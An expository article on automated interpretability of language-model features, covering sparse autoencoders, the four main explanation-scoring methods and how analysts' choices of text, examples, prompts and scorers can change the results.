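# How far automated interpretability results depend on the analyst's choices

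## How a model's features are explained and scored automatically

Automated interpretability methods use one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what some internal part of another language model responds to. Usually a second model, or a second call to the same one, then uses the description to predict the part's behaviour on new text, and the description is scored by how well the prediction succeeds. Researchers rely on these descriptions and scores because modern models have far more internal parts than people could inspect. The analyst has to choose the text, models, prompts and scoring method, and an equally competent analyst might choose differently. The more the results depend on these choices, the less useful they are as evidence about a model.

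### From neurons to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the layer's activations. These numbers affect what the model outputs next, but people cannot tell what they mean just by looking at them. An obvious way to start interpreting them is to pick a single neuron, which contributes one number to the list, and find which text makes that number large.

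Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this step in a paper for OpenAI, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using a procedure now known as explain-then-simulate. GPT-4 was given passages on which a neuron of the much smaller GPT-2 XL was highly active, and wrote a short explanation of what they had in common. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and some other text, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and true values. According to class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, the team ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. For scoring, they often mixed top passages with random ones, because most neurons are barely active on most text and a purely random sample would contain little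 activity to predict.

OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3%) had explanations that scored 0.8 or higher, and the vast majority scored poorly. This was partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on several unrelated kinds of text, so no short description fits them well.

Later in 2023 two groups proposed a better unit. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a small extra network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few ingredients out of a large stock. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations at one token, their SAE computes

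$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a fixed direction, one row of the matrix $M$, and $c_i$ is how much of that direction the SAE uses at this token. Training adjusts $M$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to minimise $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

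Each $c_i$ is a feature, a number that rises on some inputs. Many papers call it a "latent". The features of one trained SAE make up its dictionary, which is usually larger than the layer it comes from. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Typically, fewer than one per cent of the features are above zero on an input, and a feature that is active so rarely is more likely to have a single meaning.

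Training does not label features, so somebody has to work out what each one responds to. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that typical dictionaries hold between 16,384 and 262,144 features. At five minutes per feature, one person working full-time would need about eight months to label the smaller size and more than ten years to label the larger, for one layer of one model. Researchers who check features by hand usually stop at around a hundred.

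### One feature through the pipeline

Take an invented case, feature 4,127 of a dictionary with 16,384 features. Nobody knows yet what it responds to.

The analyst first collects text and runs it through the model with the SAE attached. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 10 million tokens of web text in passages of 256 tokens. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each of several collections. The analyst records the value of every feature at every token. Feature 4,127 is zero at almost every token but rises above zero in 300 passages, which are its activating examples. Some features have no activating examples. In one dictionary of about 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent were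 never active in their sample, so the choice of text had already determined which features could be explained.

Next comes selection, since 300 passages are too many to show. Four of them might look like this, with the active tokens in bold:

| Passage | Highest value of the feature |
|---|---|
| the boats lay on the mud until the **tide** came back | 9.1 |
| you can cross for two hours either side of **low water** | 7.4 |
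| the **ebb** had already begun when they cast off | 6.8 |
| a rising **tide** of complaints about the new timetable | 1.2 |

An analyst who shows only the strongest examples will leave out the fourth passage, so the explainer will have no example of a figurative tide to draw on. Sampling across the whole range may include that passage.

The explainer is the language model that reads the selected passages. It usually sees the active tokens between double angle brackets, often with their values listed, below a page of instructions. The prompt that van der Ben and colleagues used asks for a specific description in one or two sentences and for a note if the pattern is unclear. Paulo and colleagues also forbid lists of possible interpretations. For feature 4,127, the explainer might return the explanation "references to sea tides and the rise and fall of coastal water".

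Finally, the analyst gives the explanation to a scorer, a language model that uses it to predict where the feature is active. The scorer should work on passages the explainer never saw, because an explanation can fit the passages it was based on by accident, or by listing their contents, and still fail on others. The whole sequence, from choosing the text to producing the score, is called the pipeline.

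Features have no known correct explanations to compare against, so evaluation depends heavily on the score. Kim and colleagues point out that a low score can mean either that the feature has no coherent pattern to describe or that it has one the explainer missed, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### Four scores

**Simulation** is the original score of Bills and colleagues. The scorer predicts a value for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $\hat a_t$ and the true values $a_t$:

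$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}} .$$

The bars denote averages, and the sums run over all tokens of all scoring passages pooled together. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) takes this definition from OpenAI's released code. For example, if the only passage is "The ebb tide left mud", the true values might be 0, 4, 8, 0, 0. Given the explanation about coastal water, the scorer predicts 0, 5, 10, 0, 5, which is wrong about "mud" being active. The correlation is $52/\sqrt{51.2\times 70}\approx 0.87$. Halving every prediction would leave it at 0.87, so the simulation score measures how well the predictions match the pattern of true values, regardless of scale.

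A score of 1 is perfect, 0 means that the predictions have no linear relation to the true activations, and a negative score means that the predictions tend to fall as the true activations rise. Real scores can be low. Cunningham and colleagues, who were among the first to apply the Bills procedure to SAE features, reported scores for the first five features of one dictionary. The explanation "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The term "simulation" can also refer to different tasks, even within one paper. Van der Ben and colleagues define it token by token, but in the prompt they print, the scorer has to give only one number per passage, which is a coarser task.

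**Detection** is the easier task of judging whether a passage activates the feature. It came from work that the research group EleutherAI published in July 2024 and that Paulo and colleagues expanded in their paper. They argued that an explanation ought to work as a classifier, because a feature is inactive on nearly all text and knowing what it does is mostly knowing when it is inactive. Their example is a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad because it covers every real case along with many false ones. "Stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the "won't" cases. Simulation on mostly activating text barely penalizes the broad explanation, because such text contains few passages where "stop" appears and the feature stays at zero.

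To compute the score, the analyst shows the scorer a mixture of activating and non-activating passages and takes the balanced accuracy,

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac12\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{\text{all activating passages}} + \frac{\text{non-activating passages rejected}}{\text{all non-activating passages}}\right).$$

Suppose the scorer is given five passages on which feature 4,127 is active and five on which it is not. It accepts four of the activating passages and rejects four of the non-activating ones, wrongly accepting one about a river in flood. The score is the average of the two accuracy rates, (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8, while guessing would give 0.5. Some papers, including one by van der Ben and colleagues, instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random activating passage gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one, counting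 ties as half. When the scorer answers only yes or no, the two measures are equal.

**Fuzzing** applies the yes-or-no question to individual tokens. The scorer reads the explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the right tokens are marked. For feature 4,127, "the boats lay on the mud until the **tide** came back" is a correct item. There are two common ways to make an incorrect one. EleutherAI originally marked the wrong words in activating passages, as in "the **boats** lay on the mud until the tide came back". The version described on the *eleuther_fuzz* page of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, marks random tokens in passages where the feature is not active. A scorer can often reject these items just because the passage has nothing to do with the sea, so this version is a weaker test of whether the scorer can pick out the right token.

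Fuzzing also uses balanced accuracy, which matters because the stored Neuronpedia runs that Chen examined contain 20 activating and only 5 non-activating examples each. (The Neuronpedia page gives the settings as 100 of each.) If the scorer accepts 18 of the 20 and rejects 3 of the 5, its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.75, and its plain accuracy is 21 out of 25, or 84 per cent. A scorer that accepted every example would have a plain accuracy of 80 per cent but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

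**Purity** turns the procedure around. In the other three scores the language model predicts the feature. In purity, which Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, introduced, the language model never guesses at activations. It rates each passage for how clearly the passage expresses the explanation: 0 for not at all, 1 for partly, 2 for clearly. The analyst throws out the 1s, ranks the remaining passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and asks whether the passages rated 2 come out on top. The measure is average precision,

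$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the top $j$ passages that carry a 2, and $r_j$ is the share of all the 2s that the top $j$ contain.

Suppose six passages have feature values 9, 7, 6, 5, 3 and 1, and the scorer rates them 2, 2, 0, 1, 2 and 0. Leaving out the partial match, which is rated 1, the ranked ratings are 2, 2, 0, 2 and 0. The three relevant passages are at ranks one, two and four, where precision is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so purity, the average of these, is 0.92. If the unrelated passage in third place had the highest feature value instead, purity would fall to 0.64. Purity is therefore lower for a feature that is active on tides but also strongly active on something else. A random ranking scores roughly the share of passages that carry the concept, rather than 0.5 as in detection, so purity values are hard to compare between samples where that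 share differs.

The four scores can disagree about the same explanation. They also all concern only the text that activates a feature, not the feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple description. The feature is easy to describe from its effects, but its detection score was 0.6, not far above chance.

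### Where people meet the results, and what they do with them

Cost is much of the reason the field uses its present tools. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that explaining the 1.5 million features of its GPT-2 dictionaries would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. Simulation is the expensive part because the scorer has to process every token separately. EleutherAI released its code as an open-source library, first called sae-auto-interp and later delphi, and many groups now build on it.

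Most users never run a pipeline themselves and instead read explanations on Neuronpedia that someone else's pipeline produced. According to Lin (2025), *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, the site began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, built on OpenAI's data and code. By March 2025 it held more than 60 million features and other units, with over 50 million explanations. It now also has dictionaries for much newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. A visitor sees the explanation next to some activating examples and perhaps a score, but cannot always work out how the score was produced. For instance, the stored fuzzing runs include the scorer's verdicts but not which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the code.

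People use this output in three main ways, each with different requirements. One is to label a single feature. For example, a researcher might notice that feature 4,127 is active while a model answers a question about shipping, look up its explanation, and treat it as a clue to what the model is computing. This requires the explanation of that particular feature to be right, however good the explanations are on average across the dictionary.

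Researchers can also sort a dictionary by score and keep the top ten or twenty features, perhaps for steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's value to change what the model writes. This use relies on the order of the features. If a second run of the pipeline would have put twenty others at the top, the list depends more on the run than on the dictionary.

Researchers also use these scores to compare whole dictionaries. Cunningham and colleagues averaged scores over 150 features from each of several methods to argue that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons or the directions that older statistical techniques find. Papers that propose new kinds of SAE still make this sort of comparison. *C²R* (2026), for example, uses scores from GPT-5-mini to compare a standard SAE with a modified one. Only the averages matter here, so random errors on single features largely cancel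 in a big enough sample, but errors that favour one dictionary remain however many features the researchers score.

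## What counts as an analyst degree of freedom

Scoring a dictionary takes a long series of decisions, and many of them have no single right answer. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) named the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data "researcher degrees of freedom". One example is how researchers treat outliers in reaction times. In about 30 articles from one journal, most researchers discarded responses that were too fast, but they defined "too fast" differently. Some discarded the fastest 2.5 per cent, others used a limit of two standard deviations from the mean, and others a limit of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them, including the one that gives the hoped-for result.

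They also showed how bad the consequences can be with an experiment on 20 students. Those who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who heard another song. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real effect, was 0.04. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A song cannot change anyone's age. The data were real, but flexible choices in collecting and analysing them produced the result.

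In automated interpretability, an analyst degree of freedom is a choice that has more than one defensible option and may change the result. The file format for storing activations is not one, because the scores would be the same in any format. A specification is one complete set of choices that someone could run.

Choices like these can decide which of two methods looks better. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) re-examined a disputed claim that an older training algorithm, SGD with momentum, beats the popular Adam. The researchers trained an image classifier at many settings. SGD did better over a wide middle range of learning rates (roughly, the size of each training step), and Adam did better at lower and higher ones. The learning rate explained almost all of the variation in the gap between the two algorithms. Two teams that each fixed a different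 learning rate could therefore have reported clear but opposite results.

### How a single analysis can mislead

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a researcher who runs just one analysis can have the same problem with error rates as one who tries many, if different data would have led to a different analysis. They write the result as $T(y;\phi(y))$, where $y$ is the data, $\phi$ is the set of analysis choices and $T$ is the test. Because the choices depend on the data, the test's stated error rate is unreliable.

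Suppose an analyst wants to know whether dictionary A is easier to explain than dictionary B. The analyst glances at some passages, sees that A's strongest activating examples are tidy and its weaker ones are a jumble, and so shows the explainer only the strongest. If A's weaker examples had looked tidy too, the analyst would have sampled across the whole range. Either choice is sensible, and the analyst runs one pipeline and reports it honestly, but the choice favours A because the analyst made it after seeing A's examples.

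Suppose the dictionaries are equally good and there are two independent ways to compare them. The analyst looks at both, decides that the one with the larger gap must be the more sensitive measure, and tests only that one. The test is significant whenever either would have been, so the false positive rate is $1-0.95^2$, or 9.75 per cent, rather than the 5 per cent the analyst believes it to be.

Gelman and Loken add that this would not be a huge problem where real differences are large and measurements are precise. A comparison between two similar dictionaries is therefore more vulnerable to it than, say, one between SAE features and raw neurons.

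### Noise, errors and changed questions

Results can also differ for reasons other than defensible choices, such as random noise. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) separates three comparisons: several models labelling the same texts, several prompts given to one model, and several samples from one model with one prompt. Only the variation between repeated samples is noise, because the specification is unchanged.

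The draw, the random selection of text examples for a feature, is a borderline case. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are innumerable ways to draw a random sample from a dataset. Nobody would defend one random seed over another, and averaging over many draws removes the variation, whereas averaging can't settle whether to show the explainer the strongest examples or a random selection. But the draw does become a degree of freedom if an analyst tries ten seeds and reports only the best result.

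An error is an option that nobody would defend once someone pointed it out. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) separated errors from differences in judgement in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, a study of how research teams differ. They checked every team's code and told teams when coding mistakes prevented them from reproducing the results. Some teams then changed their results, while differences in judgement stayed in the study.

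Finally, two analyses may differ because they answer different questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) lists ambiguity in the research question as a source of variation, along with choices of method and undiscovered errors. Whether an option changes the question depends on the exact claim, as three harder cases show.

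**Switching from web text to code.** The invented feature 4,127, which responds to tides, would hardly ever be active on code. A poor score on code would count against the claim that the explanation covers everything the feature responds to, but not against the claim that it fits ordinary prose. The choice of text is a degree of freedom if the claim is about the feature in general, but if the claim is only about prose, using code changes the question. Van der Ben and colleagues make a similar point about features that are specific to one domain. They also found poor agreement between scores on the Pile and C4. They class both collections as general web text, so a difference in domain does not convincingly explain the disagreement.

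If a company withdraws the model an analyst used for scoring, the analyst has to choose a replacement, and several would do. The research question stays the same if the new scorer performs the same task, so the choice of scorer is a degree of freedom even though the switch was forced. It was also one before the old model was withdrawn. Scores from the two models are not directly comparable, so the old explanations need to be scored again with the new model.

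Fixing a bug in item construction does not count as an analyst degree of freedom. If the code for fuzzing marks the token after the intended one, the faulty version is an error, so correcting it does not create a second defensible option. EleutherAI's and Neuronpedia's different ways of making incorrect items both work as documented, so choosing between them is a degree of freedom. Deciding when to look for bugs can also bias the results. An analyst who checks the code only when the favoured dictionary loses will remove the mistakes that hurt it and keep the ones that help it, even if every fix is correct.

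### Counting the pipelines

A conservative count gives six choices in the pipeline. Most of the options below come from van der Ben and colleagues and from Paulo and colleagues. An analyst starting today would use newer models but would still face the same number of choices.

| Choice | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 4 | the Pile, C4, Wikipedia, GitHub code |
| Rule for selecting examples | 3 | the strongest, a random selection, some from each tenth of the activation range |
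| Explainer | 3 | Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini Flash, GPT-4o-mini |
| Explainer's prompt | 3 | basic instructions, the same with activation values shown, the same with lists of interpretations forbidden |
| Score | 4 | simulation, detection, fuzzing, purity |
| Scorer | 2 | Gemini Flash, Llama 3.1 70B |

Multiplying the options gives $4\times3\times3\times3\times4\times2 = 864$ specifications. The first four choices determine the explanation, so each feature gets 108 explanations, and the analyst scores each one eight ways.

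The total depends on which choices the analyst includes. The table omits passage length and the number of examples, and including them with two options each would raise the total to 3,456. A narrower claim would lower it. For a claim only about how well explanations pick out whole passages, detection is the natural choice among the four scores, which leaves 216 specifications. Using five draws per specification would multiply the number of runs by five without changing the number of specifications.

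An option can be defensible without being the best one. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of how social scientists use language models as instruments, found that they justify a prompt in three main ways: following the guidelines written for human annotators, reusing something from the literature, or testing several candidates. Even testing finds only the best of the few prompts the researcher thought of.

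### The cost of reporting the best result

Suppose an analyst compares two dictionaries that are in truth equally interpretable, using 12 pipelines, and reports whichever gives the best result. Each pipeline has a 5 per cent chance of showing a significant difference by accident. If the pipelines are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{12} = 1-0.95^{12} \approx 0.46 .$$

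The analyst has a 46 per cent chance of finding something to publish. With all 864 specifications, a false finding would be practically certain.

Real pipelines are not independent. They often share features, passages and explanations, so an accident that affects one is likely to affect others. If all 12 always agree, they amount to one test, and the chance of a false positive is back to 5 per cent. Simmons and colleagues simulated an intermediate case, in which a researcher measures two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, then tests each outcome and their average. This gave a false positive 9.5 per cent of the time, about the same as two independent tests, whereas three independent tests would give 14.3 per cent. When the simulated researcher could also add participants, adjust for gender and drop a condition, the rate rose to 60.7 per cent.

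Correlation also has a drawback, because it makes false positives cluster. The expected number among 12 pipelines is 0.6 whether or not they are correlated, but correlated pipelines produce false positives less often and several at a time. An analyst who sees seven pipelines agree may mistake one accident in a shared sample of text for seven confirmations.

### What happens when analysts and models differ

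These calculations assume that somebody picks the best result. Breznau and colleagues showed how widely results can vary even when analysts have no reason to favour one. They gave 73 teams, totalling 161 researchers, the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Every participant who finished became a co-author, whatever their team found. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models with numerical results. A little over half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9 per cent were significantly positive. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

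The organisers then tried to explain the spread by cataloguing 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, but these accounted for only 2.6 per cent of the variance in the estimates. The teams' expertise and prior attitudes explained little of it either. Part of the difficulty was that there were too few teams to test many combinations of decisions. Still, the result suggests that a list of six choices will miss some that matter. Interpretability researchers' analyses may differ in fewer hidden ways because many use the same software, though this also means they share its defaults.

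Aczel and colleagues took a stratified random sample of 100 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences, so their results are less open to the objection that organisers choose contentious topics, such as immigration, on which analysts are bound to disagree. At least five people reanalysed one claim from each study. Of 504 reanalyses, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite. Effect sizes were much less stable, with only 34 per cent within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Analysts disagreed less than in the immigration study, but all of them reached the original conclusion in only 34 of the 100 studies.

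AI agents now make such exercises cheap. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about a stock-market dataset for $1,558 and disagreed about as much as human teams had. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents different personas and got opposing conclusions from the same data. Of the agents' reports, 86 per cent passed an AI review of their methods, and 78 per cent were approved by a majority of human experts. An analyst could use agents in the same way to run hundreds of interpretability pipelines and report the most convenient result.

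The closest parallel to an explainer or scorer is a language model that labels text for social scientists. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion, which it calls LLM hacking whether or not it is intentional. The study collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks, such as judging whether a sentence from a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing, using several prompts per task. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, with human labels and again with each set of model labels.

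The risk measure is half the sum of three error rates: finding a difference that the human labels do not show (a false positive), missing one that they do show, and getting its direction wrong. For GPT-4o these rates were 26.3, 31.7 and 4.3 per cent, giving a risk of about 31 per cent. The smallest models had a risk of about 50 per cent, and drawing conclusions at random would give 62.5 per cent. The earlier calculation assumed a false-positive rate of 5 per cent for each pipeline, well below GPT-4o's 26.3 per cent. Because model errors are not random, even one honestly chosen configuration can have a rate much higher than 5 per cent.

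An analyst could easily produce a false result on purpose by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses with no true difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Using only the seven best models reduced this to 69.7 per cent. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the risk fell as models became more capable, so current models probably do better, though the gains were already shrinking among the larger models.

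Baumann and colleagues also found that prompt style accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variance that their statistical model could explain. But they coded only whether a prompt included worked examples and how detailed it was, and they averaged over many tasks, so this result does not show that prompts are harmless. A later study, *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), had the model Mistral label opinions on abortion. The estimated share of texts opposing abortion ranged from 37.1 per cent with a prompt about safety to 53.9 per cent with one asking for step-by-step reasoning. The true share was 67.5 per cent, so the estimate was too low with every prompt.

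*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that choosing a model means choosing a particular pattern of errors, which biases whatever the researcher estimates from the model's labels. For instance, a scorer that rated explanations about code too highly would favour a dictionary with many code features. Baumann and colleagues could count wrong conclusions because they had human labels to compare against. But nobody has a reference answer for which of two dictionaries is more interpretable, so researchers comparing dictionaries can usually measure only how often specifications disagree.

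A common safeguard is preregistration, which means publicly committing to an analysis before running it. This is hard to enforce with language models, because anyone can try an analysis on a released model and register it afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to a model that does not exist yet. This would prevent an analyst from picking a favourable scorer, but as Aczel and colleagues note, registering one analysis does not make it better than the alternatives. To find out whether the alternatives would have given the same answer, an analyst has to run them too, as in multiverse analysis.

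## Which text examples the explainer sees

The explainer's only information about a feature comes from the passages in its prompt, so an analyst can change the explanation by choosing different passages. The passages depend on five choices: which part of the activation range to draw examples from, how many examples to include, how much text to show around each active token, whether to include text on which the feature is inactive, and which corpus (collection of text) to search.

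Research groups choose examples differently. Van der Ben and colleagues normally showed the explainer the ten strongest examples, while Paulo and colleagues showed it 40 from across the range of activations. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses 16 examples from above the feature's median activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the range. These rules are all reasonable, but they will produce quite different explanations for some features.

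### One feature with three explanations

Suppose feature 4,127 activates on 300 text examples. Thirty are about sea tides, and the feature's value on them averages 7.5. The other 270 are about other things that rise and fall, such as share prices, hotel bookings or fevers, and its value on them averages 1. An analyst who can show the explainer only ten examples could end up with any of the following sets.

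| Rule | What the explainer sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The ten strongest | ten passages about sea tides | "references to sea tides" |
| One from each tenth of the range | one passage about tides, nine about other things | "things that rise and fall, such as prices, crowds or tides" |
| Ten at random | one passage about tides on average, and none about a third of the time | "fluctuating quantities, often in business or health" |

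Each explanation fits the examples behind it, and the best one depends on how the analyst weights the passages. Tides make up a tenth of what feature 4,127 responds to if every activating passage counts equally. They make up nearly half if passages are weighted by the feature's value, because the tide passages contribute 30 × 7.5 = 225 and the others contribute 270 × 1 = 270. One argument for weighting by value is that strong activations contribute more to the SAE's reconstruction. But an analyst who wants to predict when the feature is above zero should count all 300 passages equally.

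The analyst also has to choose passages for scoring, and that choice can decide which explanation scores higher. Suppose a scorer applies every explanation perfectly, and one inactive passage in ten mentions something that rises and falls. If the activating passages are drawn evenly from the whole range of activation strengths, the scorer accepts only a tenth of them under the explanation about sea tides, for a balanced accuracy of (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55. The explanation about things that rise and fall gets (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. If only the strongest activating passages are used, the tide explanation gets 1.0 and the broader one still gets 0.95.

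### Sampling from the top or from the whole range

Paulo and colleagues compared the three rules on more than 500 features from their large Gemma 2 9B dictionary. They scored each explanation on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 non-activating ones. Besides fuzzing and detection they used an embedding score, in which a small model converts the explanation and the passages into lists of numbers, and the score measures whether the explanation is closer to the activating passages than to the others. The median scores were:

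| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Some from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| None (a random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Showing the explainer only the strongest examples gave the worst fuzzing and detection scores but the best embedding score. These gaps are small compared with the differences between features. With the strongest examples, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores from 0.64 to 0.83.

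The rules differ more in the kind of mistake they lead to. Explanations written from the strongest examples were more specific, so the scorer was better at rejecting passages on which the feature was inactive. They were also less sensitive, so the scorer missed more passages on which the feature was active, especially when the activation was weak. Explanations from the other two rules also did worse on weak activations, but the drop was smaller. Paulo and colleagues point out that an analyst who scores only on the strongest passages would never notice this difference. Many earlier evaluations did roughly this, so they favoured narrow explanations.

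The rule for choosing examples can matter a lot for a single feature. One feature is active on the word "buffer" and similar words. From the strongest examples, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. From examples across the range of activation strengths, it added colloquial words such as "buff" and the name "Buffy". This longer explanation scored 0.93 on detection, and the shorter one scored 0.74.

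Another feature showed the opposite pattern. From the strongest examples, the explainer wrote an explanation about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89. From examples across the whole range, it found no theme and wrote a vague sentence about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. The two cases show that a difference of 0.02 between medians can conceal much larger differences for individual features, which partly cancel. Paulo and colleagues picked the cases as illustrations, so they don't indicate how often such large gaps occur.

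### Features with several meanings

Neither rule works well if a feature has two or three unrelated meanings and the explainer has to write a single description. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a feature's activations and group them into five clusters by meaning. The explainer then describes each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gave it several, including quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

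To score an explanation, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write text to match it and measured how well the neuron's activation separated that text from unrelated text, with 0.5 as chance. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five explanations averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single explanations. However, taking the best of five raises the score even when the explanations are worthless. The best of five random explanations from other neurons averaged 0.65. The improvement from 0.65 to 0.85 is good evidence that at least one of the method's five explanations usually describes something real. But the average across all five was only 0.65, so a typical one was no better than OpenAI's. The method did much worse on SAE features, with best-of-five averages of 0.57 for GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for Gemma 2.

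They also took excerpts from lower in the activation range. The best-of-five score stayed at 0.85 for the top quarter but fell to 0.69 for the bottom quarter, close to the result for random explanations. For these neurons, at least, weakly activating excerpts gave the explainer little useful information. The drop also partly reflects the scoring method, which gives higher scores to explanations that produce strong activations.

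Clustering would help with feature 4,127 only if the sample included excerpts about tides and excerpts about other things that rise and fall. If every excerpt were about tides, all five clusters would contain only excerpts about tides.

### How many examples

With more examples, the explainer is less likely to miss a rare meaning. Ten random passages for feature 4,127 would include nothing about tides 34 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for 40 passages. More examples also make it easier to tell a real pattern from a coincidence. If three of four passages happen to come from news reports, the explainer may well mention news, but it is less likely to do so if it also sees 36 passages from elsewhere.

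In practice, showing the explainer more examples helps only modestly. When Paulo and colleagues increased the number of examples from 10 to 40, the median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 to 0.76 and the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74. With 60 examples, both medians were 0.01 lower than with 40. The benefit seems to level off for the explainer they used, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, but a newer model might make better use of a long list.

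The number of examples required also affects which features an analyst can study. Van der Ben and colleagues found 258 features of their Pythia-160M dictionary with at least one activating example in their sample of the Pile, but only 143 with ten. An analyst who requires ten examples loses almost half of these features and keeps the more frequently active ones. Accepting fewer examples keeps the rare features in the study, but their explanations will rest on less evidence.

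### How much surrounding text

Results depend on how much text the model reads when the analyst records its activations, and on how much of that text the explainer sees. The amount the model reads can determine whether a feature is active at all. When Paulo and colleagues lengthened the passages from 256 tokens to 1,024, the length used in training, the share of features in the large Gemma dictionary that were never active fell from 15 to 5 per cent. Some features presumably depend on a long stretch of earlier text.

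The explainer usually sees much less text than the model does, often about 32 tokens. If a passage mentions the tide and then, 50 tokens later, says "it turned at noon", the model can connect the two, but the explainer sees only that something turned. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to do badly at explaining features that depend on distant context. But they found that changing the length of the examples made little difference to overall scores, which would make sense if most features depend mainly on nearby words.

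The analyst also has to decide where each example ends. Paulo and colleagues let the active token fall anywhere in the example, so the explainer often sees text that comes after it. The models in these studies read from left to right, so later words cannot have affected the feature's value. If a feature becomes active before "came back" in "until the tide came back", an explainer might still decide that the feature is about things returning. Kopf and colleagues tell the explainer that activations depend only on earlier words. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ends each example at the token of interest, which removes the misleading text but can give the scorer a clue about where to look if the scoring passages have the same format.

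### Text on which the feature is inactive

Activating examples alone cannot show how broad a feature's meaning is. Ten passages about sea tides are also about the coast, water and nature, so the explainer has to guess which description is right and will probably choose the one that seems most natural. If the feature is inactive on a passage about a river in flood, that rules out "rising water". A random inactive passage, such as a recipe, would rule out almost nothing. The useful inactive passages are near misses that differ from the activating examples in one respect.

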